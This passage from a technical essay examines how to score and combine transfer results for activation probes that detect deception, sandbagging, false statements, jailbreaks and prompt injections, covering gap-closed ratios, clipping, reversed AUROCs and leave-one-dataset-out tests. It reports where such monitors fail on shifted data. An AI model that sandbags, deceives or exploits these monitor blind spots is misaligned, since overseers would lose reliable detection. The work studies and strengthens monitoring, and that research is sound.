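| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.65 | 0.97 | −47% |
| Science questions | 0.86 | 0.94 | −450% |

On the arithmetic datasets, the Bob labels are negatively correlated with the correct ones, so the floor is below chance and a probe that does no better than chance scores above 0%. Ordinary logistic regression has a PGR of 59% on squaring, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59, or only 28% after correcting for chance. On the science questions, the Bob rule accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage. Such answers are often right, so the floor is high and a probe has to perform well just to reach 0%.

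Mallen and colleagues were asking how much a probe adds when the model's output can't be trusted, and PGR is still a sensible measure of that. It doesn't show whether the probe is any good by itself.

Other studies choose other floors. The 78% and 25% from Yoo and Skapars in the previous section have the ordinary role-play probe as the floor and the probe that used target labels as the ceiling. The same results look like this on the three scales:

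| Target | Score | Plain ratio | Chance-corrected | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.881 | 95% | 89% | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.662 | 80% | 49% | 25% |

One sandbagging probe reached 80% of the oracle's AUROC but closed only 25% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the oracle. The 25% is the right figure for judging the selection method, since the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.606 without it.

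Differential elicitation, the measure from Clymer and colleagues, subtracts a baseline from the transferred model's score but not from the reference score. A transferred model that matched the reference score perfectly would therefore have averaged only 48% in their study, whereas PGR would have given 100%.

### When the floor and the ceiling are close together

The price of a higher floor is a smaller number to divide by. One of the datasets used by Mallen and colleagues asks whether a given person wrote a given book, and the Bob rule looks only at whether the first name is right. The floor and the ceiling for this dataset both round to 0.64. Here are some of the resulting PGR values:

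| Method | PGR on the authors dataset |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 538% |
| Logistic regression | 66% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | −276% |
| CCS, trained on easy Alice questions | −1,459% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | −2,380% |

(CCS, or contrast-consistent search, looks for a truth direction without labels, by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts.)

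Two numbers that both round to 0.64 differ by less than 0.01, so the whole range from 538% to −2,380% covers less than 0.30 in AUROC. If the two numbers differed by 0.005, for instance, the top method would have scored 0.67 and the bottom one 0.52, which is a real difference but much smaller than the percentages suggest.

Dividing by the gap between the floor and the ceiling also magnifies small errors. If the probe's AUROC is off by 0.01, PGR is off by 3 percentage points with the average gap of 0.34, 25 points with a gap of 0.04, and 200 points with a gap of 0.005. Errors in the floor and the ceiling add to this.

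On the capitals dataset, the floor is 0.89 and the ceiling is 0.93, a gap of only 0.04. Logistic regression has an AUROC of about 0.85 there, which is 92% of the ceiling as a plain ratio and 82% after chance correction, but its PGR is −93%.

If the ceiling is below the floor, PGR ranks methods backwards. With a floor of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.78, a score of 0.85 gives −250% and a score of 0.70 gives +500%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid in such cases and leaves those entries blank. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak supervisors were not meaningful, and used test accuracy in its main results instead.

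Chance correction has the same weakness when the reference is poor. A reference AUROC of 0.55 is only 0.05 above chance, so a transferred probe at 0.70 recovers 400%. The plain ratio is much steadier, because the reference is hardly ever below 0.5, and above that level an error of 0.01 in the probe's score moves the ratio by less than two percentage points. But the plain ratio means little when the reference is weak, since a coin flip recovers 83% of a reference of 0.60. The chance-corrected percentage is more meaningful, but on such a dataset it is mostly noise. Changing the floor doesn't solve this, because no probe does well enough on the dataset for a percentage to be informative.

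### Averaging the scores or averaging the ratios

Mallen and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging the AUROC values, the floors and the ceilings over datasets, then calculating the overall PGR from those three averages. They give two reasons in an appendix. PGR values are noisy and heavy-tailed, since a small denominator can make them arbitrarily large. They are also more interested in the PGR of the whole population of cases than in an average of separate PGRs.

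The order can change which method ranks higher. The reported overall figures are 75% for logistic regression on contrast pairs and 69% for difference-in-means, but averaging the 11 separate dataset percentages in the same table gives 27% and 88%. Nearly all of the reversal comes from the `authors` dataset, where logistic regression has −276% and difference-in-means has 538%.

Dividing the averages is the same as taking a weighted average of the separate percentages, with each dataset's gap as its weight:

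overall PGR = Σ (gap × PGR) / Σ gap

The 11 gaps add up to about 3.7, so the squaring dataset, with a gap of 0.56, gets 15% of the weight. The capitals dataset gets about 1%, and the authors dataset less than 0.3%. Datasets that can't distinguish good probes from bad ones hardly count, which is what one would want.

The weights also make a dataset count for more if its gap is large because its floor is far below chance, as squaring's is, than if the model's mistakes on it are milder. Someone who cares equally about every kind of question would not choose these weights. They are also easy to overlook, because "75% on average" sounds like an ordinary mean.

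### What clipping does to an average

Clipping is the other common remedy. Recovered accuracy, for example, counts any percentage above 100% as 100%. Some measures could also count any negative percentage as 0%.

Capping each dataset's result at 100% prevents a result above 100% on one dataset from making up for a shortfall on another. For example, a probe that recovers 110% on one dataset and 90% on another averages 100% without the cap and 95% with it. Probes that recover 100% and 90%, or 150% and 90%, also average 95% with the cap.

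Capping results at 100% lowers the average score of probes that match their reference, as well as those that beat it. Because of sampling error, a probe exactly as good as its reference will measure above 100% about half the time. The cap reduces those results to 100% but leaves the results below 100% unchanged. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error σ, this lowers the average by σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With a standard error of five percentage points, a probe that equals its reference therefore scores 98% on average.

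Larger test sets reduce this loss because they reduce σ, but adding more datasets doesn't, since the loss occurs in every dataset. *How well do truth probes generalise?* used up to 2,000 test questions per dataset, so the effect there should be small. With 2,000 questions and two probes that are each 90% accurate, the standard error of the ratio is about one point, and the cap lowers the result by about 0.4 of a point. With 100 questions, the loss would be nearly two points.

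A lower limit at zero has the opposite effect and raises the average result. A probe that is exactly as good as the floor will score above it half the time, and the limit changes its negative results to zero, so its expected percentage is +0.4σ instead of 0. This matters most when the gap is small. If the AUROC has a standard error of 0.01 and the gap is 0.04, σ is 25 percentage points and this probe gets 10% on average. With limits at both ends and a very small gap, nearly every result is 0% or 100%, more or less at random.

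The quirky-model results show how that plays out. The calculations below use the dataset figures published by Mallen and colleagues:

| How the 11 datasets are combined | Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then divide (as reported) | 75% | 69% |
| Average the percentages | 27% | 88% |
| Clip each percentage to 0–100%, then average | 61% | 65% |
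| Leave out capitals and authors, then average | 75% | 68% |

Clipping brings both averages into a believable range, but the wrong method still ranks first. On the authors dataset, clipping turns −276% into 0% and 538% into 100%, so a dataset that provides almost no information about the two methods still separates them by 100 points. Leaving out the two datasets with tiny gaps gives nearly the same result as the reported method.

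There is still a reasonable case for capping results at 100%. Suppose a probe scores 80% on nine datasets and 400% on a tenth, where the reference probe was poor. The plain mean is 112%, which makes the probe look better than probes trained on the target data, although it beat them on only one dataset. With a cap, the mean is 82%. A cap also fits the everyday meaning of "recovered", since nobody can recover more than all of something. And when a study tests whether a probe works everywhere, a surplus on one dataset shouldn't hide a failure on another.

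But clipping often removes the information a reader would most like to know. Srey and colleagues got a result of 114% against a reference probe trained on 64 labels, which is a sign that the reference is weak. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained large image models on a small model's labels and tested them on 19 kinds of corrupted photograph. On 11 of the 19, PGR was negative, meaning the large model did worse than the small one that had supervised it. Clipping at zero would make those 11 cases look like no gain rather than a loss.

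It seems best to publish the floor, the ceiling and s for every dataset, so that readers can compute whichever percentage they want. A study that clips should also report the unclipped mean and how many values clipping changed. Datasets with a very small gap between floor and ceiling are better left out, by a rule fixed before anyone sees the results.

### Below 0.5: reversed or useless?

A lower limit at chance level also hides the difference between a useless probe and a reversed one. AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.16 both become 0%, but the first probe is useless, while the second separates the two classes as well as a probe at 0.84, with the ranking reversed. By the bell-curve formula in the first section, the average scores of the two classes are 1.4 standard deviations apart at both 0.16 and 0.84. The reversed probe is a worse monitor than the useless one, because anyone who trusts its ranking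 will look at the honest responses first.

Published papers disagree on how to interpret an AUROC below 0.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes it to mean that a feature separates the classes in the opposite direction from the expected one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares probes with confidence scores for finding errors, fixes the direction of each confidence score in advance so that higher always means "error". It then describes values below 0.5 as non-predictive. Fixing the direction in advance is good practice, but that description fits only values close to 0.5. A score with an AUROC reliably at 0.2 predicts errors well, but lower scores indicate errors.

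In the quirky-model experiments, Mallen and colleagues also computed AUROC on only the questions where the Alice and Bob answers differ. An AUROC of 1 there means that the probe follows the correct answer, and 0 means that it follows the Bob answer. Some probes from the later layers scored near 0, which means they had learned to predict what the model would output.

An experiment that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 shows how often reversals can happen. It used three datasets of honest and deceptive responses published by the evaluation group Apollo Research, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written the responses. The researcher fed them to five smaller models with one to nine billion parameters. For each model, the researcher trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two datasets.

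The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 transfer tests. Of those 30 values, 11 were below 0.5, some of them far below. All five probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses in reverse, with values from 0.157 to 0.273 and standard errors of at most 0.016, so sampling error can't explain the reversal. Good transfer and reversed transfer cancel out when raw AUROC values are averaged, so a mean near 0.5, the value expected from guessing, can result from either mixed results or useless probes.

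*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 models, reports similar collapses on shifted data, with transfer values as low as 0.147.

### What made the ranking reverse?

Other results make it doubtful that these models represent role-play and sandbagging in opposite ways. Yoo and Skapars used the same role-play training data and sandbagging test data as the forum experiment, and one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but got 0.606 where the forum experiment got 0.157. Both averaged the activations over the whole response. But Yoo and Skapars used layer 15 of 32 and rescaled the activations, while the forum experiment used a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the model. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

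The forum researcher then tried a different explanation. The role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions in a fixed format, so perhaps averaging over every token made the probe sensitive to format. The follow-up compared two ways of building the probe, one averaging over all the response tokens and one over only the last four. It also tested each probe on two versions of the 912 sandbagging responses: the original text and a one-sentence template stating the chosen answer. After settling the design on other models, the researcher ran the main test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

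| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, changing which tokens were averaged moved the AUROC from well below chance to slightly above it. The template raised the AUROC under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other. These two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), or by 0.395 after the researcher corrected a formatting mistake in the training responses.

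The reversal is therefore evidence about the whole procedure, including the choice of tokens, and doesn't establish how the model represents deception. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, because the template removed both the model's reasoning and the formatting. Removing only the format tags had not helped in earlier trials. The data also contain a shortcut, since knowing only which question set an item came from separates the deceptive responses from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.946. The pattern did appear within each question set, but one set had only 21 deceptive examples and another had only 29 honest ones.

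Yoo and Skapars also found a reversal, and their result suggests one way it can happen. They picked the components that a probe trained on sandbagging relied on most, then trained a new probe on role-play data using only those components. The new probe's AUROC on sandbagging was below chance. The components were informative about sandbagging, but training on role-play data apparently gave some of the important ones weights with the wrong sign.

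### Random directions can look reversed, or good

We can use a standard error to judge whether an AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance variation in the test examples would explain, but not whether the probe learned anything. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, checked this by scoring the same data with random directions.

The task was to detect when a model silently corrects a text. Yen changed a year in biographies of well-known people and asked a model to split each biography into separate claims, correcting any errors. The model sometimes restored the true year from memory and sometimes copied the altered one. The probe was trained on another task, in which a passage contradicts facts the model has learned. Its AUROC looks like excellent transfer at the last layer (0.98) but a clear reversal at layers 8 and 11 (0.22 and 0.18 on this kind of comparison).

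But for 1,000 random directions at the last layer, the middle 95% of AUROC values ran from 0.09 to 0.91. The bands at the other layers were also wide, and the values at layers 8 and 11 fell inside them, so an arbitrary direction could have produced the same reversals. The 0.98 fell outside its layer's band, and that layer was the only one to pass after correction for testing 21 layers. No layer passed when the random directions were drawn to follow the variation in the claims' own activations.

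The two checks measure different things. A fixed direction has a definite AUROC on a given pair of classes. When the classes differ strongly in a few directions, most random directions will pick up part of that difference, with either sign. Yen suspects this happened here but didn't test it. Probes trained on the claims themselves reached 0.98 to 1.00, so the two classes were easy to separate.

Yen also traced some below-chance results to the way the data was split. The examples came in pairs with almost the same text and opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, and the probe then gave the test example the label of its near-copy. Keeping each pair together raised held-out accuracy at layer 8 from 24% to 56%. A score far below chance on the kind of data the probe was trained on is a good reason to look for this kind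 of bug.

### When choosing the sign uses target labels

If a probe ranks everything in reverse, one can multiply its scores by −1. In the forum experiment this would have turned the five role-play results into values between about 0.73 and 0.84. Some studies, including *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, do it automatically by reporting whichever is larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. Whether this is legitimate depends on whose labels decide the sign:

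| How the sign is chosen | Target labels used? |
|---|---|
| Training labels from the source fix it | no |
| Validation data from the source fix it | no |
| A few labelled target examples fix it, and others are used for the test | yes, but the test is fair |
| The larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC on the test data | yes, the test labels themselves |

The last option uses one bit of information from the test labels to choose the probe's sign. For a probe with no signal, this raises the expected AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.5 plus 0.8 standard errors, an increase of only two or three hundredths with a few hundred test examples. The increase is much larger when AUROC varies widely between random directions. If the random AUROC values found by Yen roughly follow a bell curve, choosing the better sign each time would give an untrained direction an average of about 0.67.

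*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured this effect for CCS. CCS uses no labels, so its training doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", and the original evaluation swapped all the predictions whenever accuracy was below 50%. Under the same rule, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. The post therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. A creator of CCS replied that the trained probes still did much better, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. Both points are fair, and the second requires measuring the random baseline first.

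Mallen and colleagues used a stricter form of this baseline. They drew ten million random AUROC values from probes whose sign had been fixed using only the easy Alice questions. A slight majority of these probes still ranked the hard Bob questions the right way round. In one comparison, where CCS trained on all the questions at once, they used the correct labels to set the sign and described this as an oracle. CCS still recovered only 15% of the gap.

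A few labelled target examples are usually enough to find the sign when the true AUROC is far from 0.5, which is when the sign matters most. If the true AUROC is 0.16, one randomly chosen pair of a deceptive and an honest response will show the reversal 84% of the time, and a majority vote over five separate pairs (ten labelled examples) will show it 97% of the time. If the true AUROC is 0.45, five pairs give the right answer only 59% of the time, but flipping the sign would then gain little. Without any labelled examples of the new kind of deception, one cannot tell from the probe's scores alone which of these cases applies.

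## How are results on many datasets combined into one verdict?

Most studies test a probe on several target datasets and report the mean score, which may not reflect how well the probe does on any of them. The role-play probe from Yoo and Skapars had AUROC values of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on its three targets, with a mean of 0.729. The lowest score was on sandbagging. A probe that scored 0.73 on all three targets would have about the same mean but would be a much better choice for someone worried about sandbagging.

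### Comparing probes trained on different datasets

The mean is also an unfair way to choose between probes with different training data. Here are some invented recovered accuracies for three probes on four datasets:

| Trained on | Cities | Numbers | Reviews | Trivia | Mean of all four | Mean without own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 100% | 90% | 60% | 85% | 83.8% | 78.3% |
| Numbers | 92% | 100% | 62% | 80% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
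| Reviews | 84% | 82% | 100% | 78% | 86.0% | 81.3% |

The review probe has the highest mean only because reviews are the hardest dataset to transfer to and no other probe was trained on them. Leaving out each probe's own dataset doesn't fix this, because the review probe's mean then excludes the hardest dataset while the other two probes' means still include it.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* gets round the problem by comparing two probes at a time, using only the datasets that neither of them trained on. The best probe is the one with the most wins. If the higher average on the shared datasets counts as a win, the example gives:

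| Pair | Datasets used | Averages | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and numbers | reviews, trivia | 72.5% and 71.0% | Cities |
| Cities and reviews | numbers, trivia | 87.5% and 80.0% | Cities |
| Numbers and reviews | cities, trivia | 86.0% and 81.0% | Numbers |

The city probe has two wins, the number probe has one, and the review probe, which came first on both means, has none.

Counting wins ignores their size. The city probe's 1.5-point lead over the number probe counts as much as its 7.5-point lead over the review probe. The wins can also form a cycle. Suppose all three probes score 80% on trivia, so the remaining dataset decides each comparison. The city probe could beat the number probe on reviews (70% to 60%), the number probe could beat the review probe on cities (90% to 80%), and the review probe could beat the city probe on numbers (90% to 80%). Each probe would then have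 one win, so there would be no best probe.

Circles should be rarer with the 18 datasets in the original study, because any two probes with different training data share 16 test datasets. A probe's number of wins also depends on which other probes are compared. Adding 50 near-copies of the number probe would give about 50 extra wins to any probe that beats it.

A simpler solution is to keep a few datasets out of every probe's training data and compare all the probes on those. In the example, trivia is such a dataset, and the scores of 85%, 80% and 78% put the probes in a consistent order and show how far apart they are. This leaves fewer datasets to train on.

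### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Anyone building a real monitor would probably train it on all the suitable data they had, rather than on one dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation tests this approach by training a probe on every dataset but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. It also allows a fair comparison of methods, because every method is tested on every dataset, each time with a probe that wasn't trained on that dataset.

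Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used it for probes that detect malicious prompts. These include jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent reads. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, two of which Fomin merged. The usual method, five-fold cross-validation, splits the whole collection at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so nearly every test prompt has others from the same dataset in the training data. The two methods gave very different AUROC values:

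| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Some of the datasets come with official test sets. The AUROC on these was high (0.997 for Llama) because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The drop in accuracy from leaving a dataset out of training varied a lot between datasets. On `jayavibhav`, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1%, while on `safeguard` it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

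One likely reason for the high cross-validation scores is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label those prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Fomin concludes that those directions partly overlap with the ones that carry information about harm, and doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

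David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, a study of how typing errors affect probes, repeated the evaluation with 11 more datasets, for a total of 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. They tested five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe that reads only the last token had an AUROC of 0.998 in distribution and averaged 0.814 on held-out datasets, a loss of 0.18. The best average on held-out datasets was 0.918, from a probe that reads the whole prompt and learns how much weight to give each token. Because 0.998 and 0.918 come from different probes, the difference between them isn't the loss for either one.

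These means cover only seven of the 29 datasets, because AUROC compares malicious prompts with harmless ones and so needs both. Nine of the other datasets contain only malicious prompts, and 13, including the collection of Enron emails, contain only harmless ones. For these datasets, one can report only the share of attacks caught or the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, and both depend on a cut-off.

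Some of the worst results are therefore missing from the mean AUROC. At a cut-off of 0.5, each of the five probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of the harmless prompts in APIGen-MT, a set of conversations in which a model uses software tools.

### Averaging AUROC values or pooling the scores

There are two ways to get one AUROC from several datasets. One can calculate it for each dataset and average the results, or put all the scores into one list and calculate it once. The second method, pooling, also compares positives from one dataset with negatives from another. This matters if scores run higher on one dataset than on another, as in this invented example:

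| Dataset | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | all four | all four | 0.75 |

The ranking is perfect within each dataset, so the mean is 1. But in the pooled list, the two positives from the second dataset score below the two negatives from the first, so four of the 16 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order.

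David and colleagues report both figures for the seven datasets with two classes:

| Type of probe | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| Small neural network (MLP), all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention, learned weight for each token | 0.918 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax, highest values over all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 |

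The attention probe has the best mean result across datasets, but the linear probe on 16 tokens is best when the datasets are pooled. Pooling lowers the MLP's result by almost 0.10, which David and colleagues attribute to scores that aren't comparable between held-out datasets. Based on the published sizes and class shares of the seven datasets, only about one in eight of the pooled pairs has both members from the same dataset, so the pooled figure mostly measures how comparable the scores are across datasets.

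Scores from different datasets may not be comparable, for two reasons. One probe may give generally higher scores to some kinds of text than to others. In a leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the scores for each dataset also come from a different probe. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns about the second problem in ordinary cross-validation, where each trained classifier can add its own constant to its scores and so bias the pooled AUROC, usually downwards. If the held-out part has many positives, the training data have fewer than usual, so the classifier tends to give lower scores to the part where most examples should score high.

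In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, this bias lowered the average pooled AUROC on shuffled labels from the expected 0.5 to 0.41 when the parts had uneven class shares. Balancing the classes across the parts brought it to 0.48 or 0.49. Both probe studies gave the two classes equal weight in training, which should reduce this bias, but other differences between the probes remain. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out figures are also pooled, so part of the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 may come from mismatched scores rather than worse ranking within each dataset.

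Whether to pool all the examples or average the groups equally depends on the question. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that a pooled metric describes performance on a randomly chosen example, while an equal average describes performance on a randomly chosen group. In its example, a classifier is 90% accurate on a group of 10 examples and 80% accurate on a group of 90. The average over groups is 85%, but the pooled accuracy is 81%.

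How to combine AUROCs also depends on how the cut-off will be used. A company that sets a separate cut-off for each product mainly needs good ranking within each kind of text. A monitor with one cut-off for all traffic needs scores that are comparable across kinds of text, so a low pooled AUROC is a warning. The warning would be clearer if all the pooled scores came from one probe trained on none of the test datasets, since the monitor would also be a single probe.

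### How much depends on the choice of datasets?

Either kind of average depends on which datasets the researchers chose. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on each of four factual datasets and 0.55 on each of two kinds of lie. Its mean AUROC is 0.83. Adding ten more factual datasets on which it also gets 0.97 raises the mean to 0.92, although the probe is no better at detecting lies.

Testing on a narrow range of shifts can make transfer look perfect. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies about one subject and tested them on lies about two others, and all six transfer tests gave an AUROC of 1.000. But the lies on every subject followed the same template, so the probes may have learned the template instead of deception, as the paper acknowledges. It leaves transfer between formats to future work.

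Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can have the same weakness when two datasets are alike. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful help. When Fomin held out one at a time, leaving the other in the training data, accuracy on such requests was 71.1%. Holding out both reduced it to 44.6%. For indirect prompt injections, holding out the whole category made almost no difference (62.3% and 61.6%).

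Changing the training datasets can matter just as much. The 29 datasets in the later study include all 18 from the earlier one, and both studies used a linear probe on the last layer of the same Llama model. When OpenOrca was held out of training, the earlier probe correctly classified 98.0% of OpenOrca's harmless prompts, and the later one only 60.9%. The training methods and samples differ somewhat, so the extra datasets may not be the cause. Even so, the earlier result was not enough to conclude that such probes handle OpenOrca reliably.

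Two studies of truth probes can reach opposite conclusions if they test different shifts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, a study from Apple, found that classifiers for correct answers fail to transfer between tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying and colleagues, found that probes transfer well between five kinds of truth but not to sycophantic lies.

They also tested what they call expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed here too. Probes trained on this inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which means they tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round. Training on all the datasets together worked well,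 so there is a direction that suits them all, but training on one kind of data doesn't find it.

How far away a target is also depends on the model. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes for ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training, and similar probes had 0.62 after it. Prompt wording matters too. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on bare statements transferred poorly when the prompt first asked the model whether the statement was correct.

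### Can the angle between two probes predict transfer?

Ying and colleagues explained nearly all of their transfer results by comparing the probes' weights. The usual way to compare two lists of weights is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. However, it was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some with excellent transfer. This is because an activation in this model has 8,192 numbers but varies mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Differences between two probes along the other directions lower their cosine similarity but hardly affect their scores.

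The adjusted version, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives more weight to directions along which the target activations vary more:

similarity = (aᵀΣb) / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples. A linear fit on this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

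This helps explain why transfer fails, but it can't replace a transfer test. One of the two probes has to be trained on the target dataset, which requires labels, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUROC directly.

### Does success on one new dataset predict success on another?

The choice of test datasets would matter less if performance on one predicted performance on the others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using fine-tuned language models rather than probes. They trained each model on one dataset to judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first, and tested it on seven other datasets. The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, was right 86.0% of the time on one of the seven (MNLI) and 49.7% of the time on another (PAWS), where guessing gives 50%.

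Scores on two test sets often rise and fall together simply because some models are better at the task in general. To remove this effect, one study tested each model repeatedly during training and used its in-distribution accuracy at each point to predict its accuracy on each new dataset. If the prediction was 70% and the model got 74%, the difference was +4 points. The study then checked whether these differences were correlated between pairs of test sets.

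They found no general pattern. Results on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The evidence comes from one type of task and from changes during training, so it may not carry over to probes. But people choosing a probe face a similar problem, because the candidates often have nearly the same in-distribution score. Given these results, they have little reason to assume that the probe that does best on one new dataset will also do best on the next.

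### What to report besides the mean

The most useful addition is the full grid of results, with the number of positives and negatives in each dataset. David and colleagues publish one, and it shows differences that an average would hide. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the linear probe caught 100% of the attacks and the MultiMax probe caught 6.6%, although MultiMax had higher overall accuracy.

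A study should also report its worst result on any dataset, since the inputs from an attacker or an unlucky user may resemble that dataset. Worst results are hard to compare across studies, partly because the minimum tends to fall as a study adds datasets. A careful study with 29 datasets can therefore look worse than a careless one with three. A tiny dataset can also produce an extreme score by luck. *Validating the Validation* (2019), which reanalysed a comparison of models for drug discovery, describes a test set with two active compounds and one inactive one. AUROC on that set can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and one model scored 0. The same model scored 0.69 and 0.56 on the other two test sets, but its unweighted mean across all three is 0.42.

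Finally, the uncertainty estimate should account for the choice of datasets. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC of 0.912. The interval is so narrow because it reflects only the sampling of prompts, of which there are 105,000, with the datasets held fixed. New data is in effect another dataset, and scores vary much more between datasets than this interval suggests.

In the study by David and colleagues, the attention probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.057 across seven datasets. If those datasets were a random sample, the standard error of the mean would be 0.057/√7, or 0.022, and a rough 95% interval for the mean would be 0.87 to 0.97. The linear probe on the last token had a standard deviation of 0.164, so the interval would be 0.66 to 0.97.

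A bootstrap can include both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw as many datasets as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn dataset, draw positives and negatives in the same way.
3. Calculate the mean AUROC.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

To compare two probes, one should use the same resampled sets of datasets for both and record the difference each time. Closely related datasets, such as AdvBench and HarmBench, should be drawn as a single unit because they aren't independent tests. The resulting interval applies only to data similar to what is already in the collection. If every dataset consists of factual statements, resampling them can't show how the probe would do on sycophantic lies.

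## What goes wrong when validation data choose the probe or the reference score?

Researchers usually train probes at many layers, often with several methods, and keep the one that scores best on some labelled examples. If those examples come from the target dataset, the transfer score is for a probe that researchers could not have picked without target labels. If the final score is computed on the same examples, it is also inflated, because the chosen probe scored best partly by luck. Researchers pick the reference probe in the same way, and an inflated reference score makes transfer look worse.

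### Whose labels chose the probe?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out the common ways of choosing a model when the test data differ from the training data. Applied to probes, and with one bad habit added at the end, they look like this:

| Labels that choose the probe | Labels that score it | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation data | Target test data | How well a probe works on the target if nobody has target labels |
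| Target validation data | Other target examples | How well it works for someone with enough target labels to compare candidates |
| Target test data | The same examples | How well the best candidate did in hindsight |

Most transfer studies are meant to show that a probe built from one kind of data works on another, and only source validation supports that claim.

Target validation measures how well a probe does when target labels are available to choose it, so the score can be too high for a user who has none. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, describes splitting the target data in two, choosing the model on one part and reporting its score on the other. Luck doesn't inflate the score, because the examples used to calculate it weren't used to choose the model. But target labels still help find a better model, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten layers all give 95% accuracy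 on the source, while their true accuracies on the target are spread evenly from 60% to 80%. Someone with plenty of target labels will find the layer that gives 80%, but someone with only source labels has no reason to prefer any layer and should expect 70% on average.

The 92.8% that the best probe recovered in *How well do truth probes generalise?* is one example. It is a fair estimate for that probe, but choosing the probe required validation labels from many datasets. Someone with labels only from the probe's training dataset would not have known which algorithm and layer to use, though most nearby choices did almost as well.

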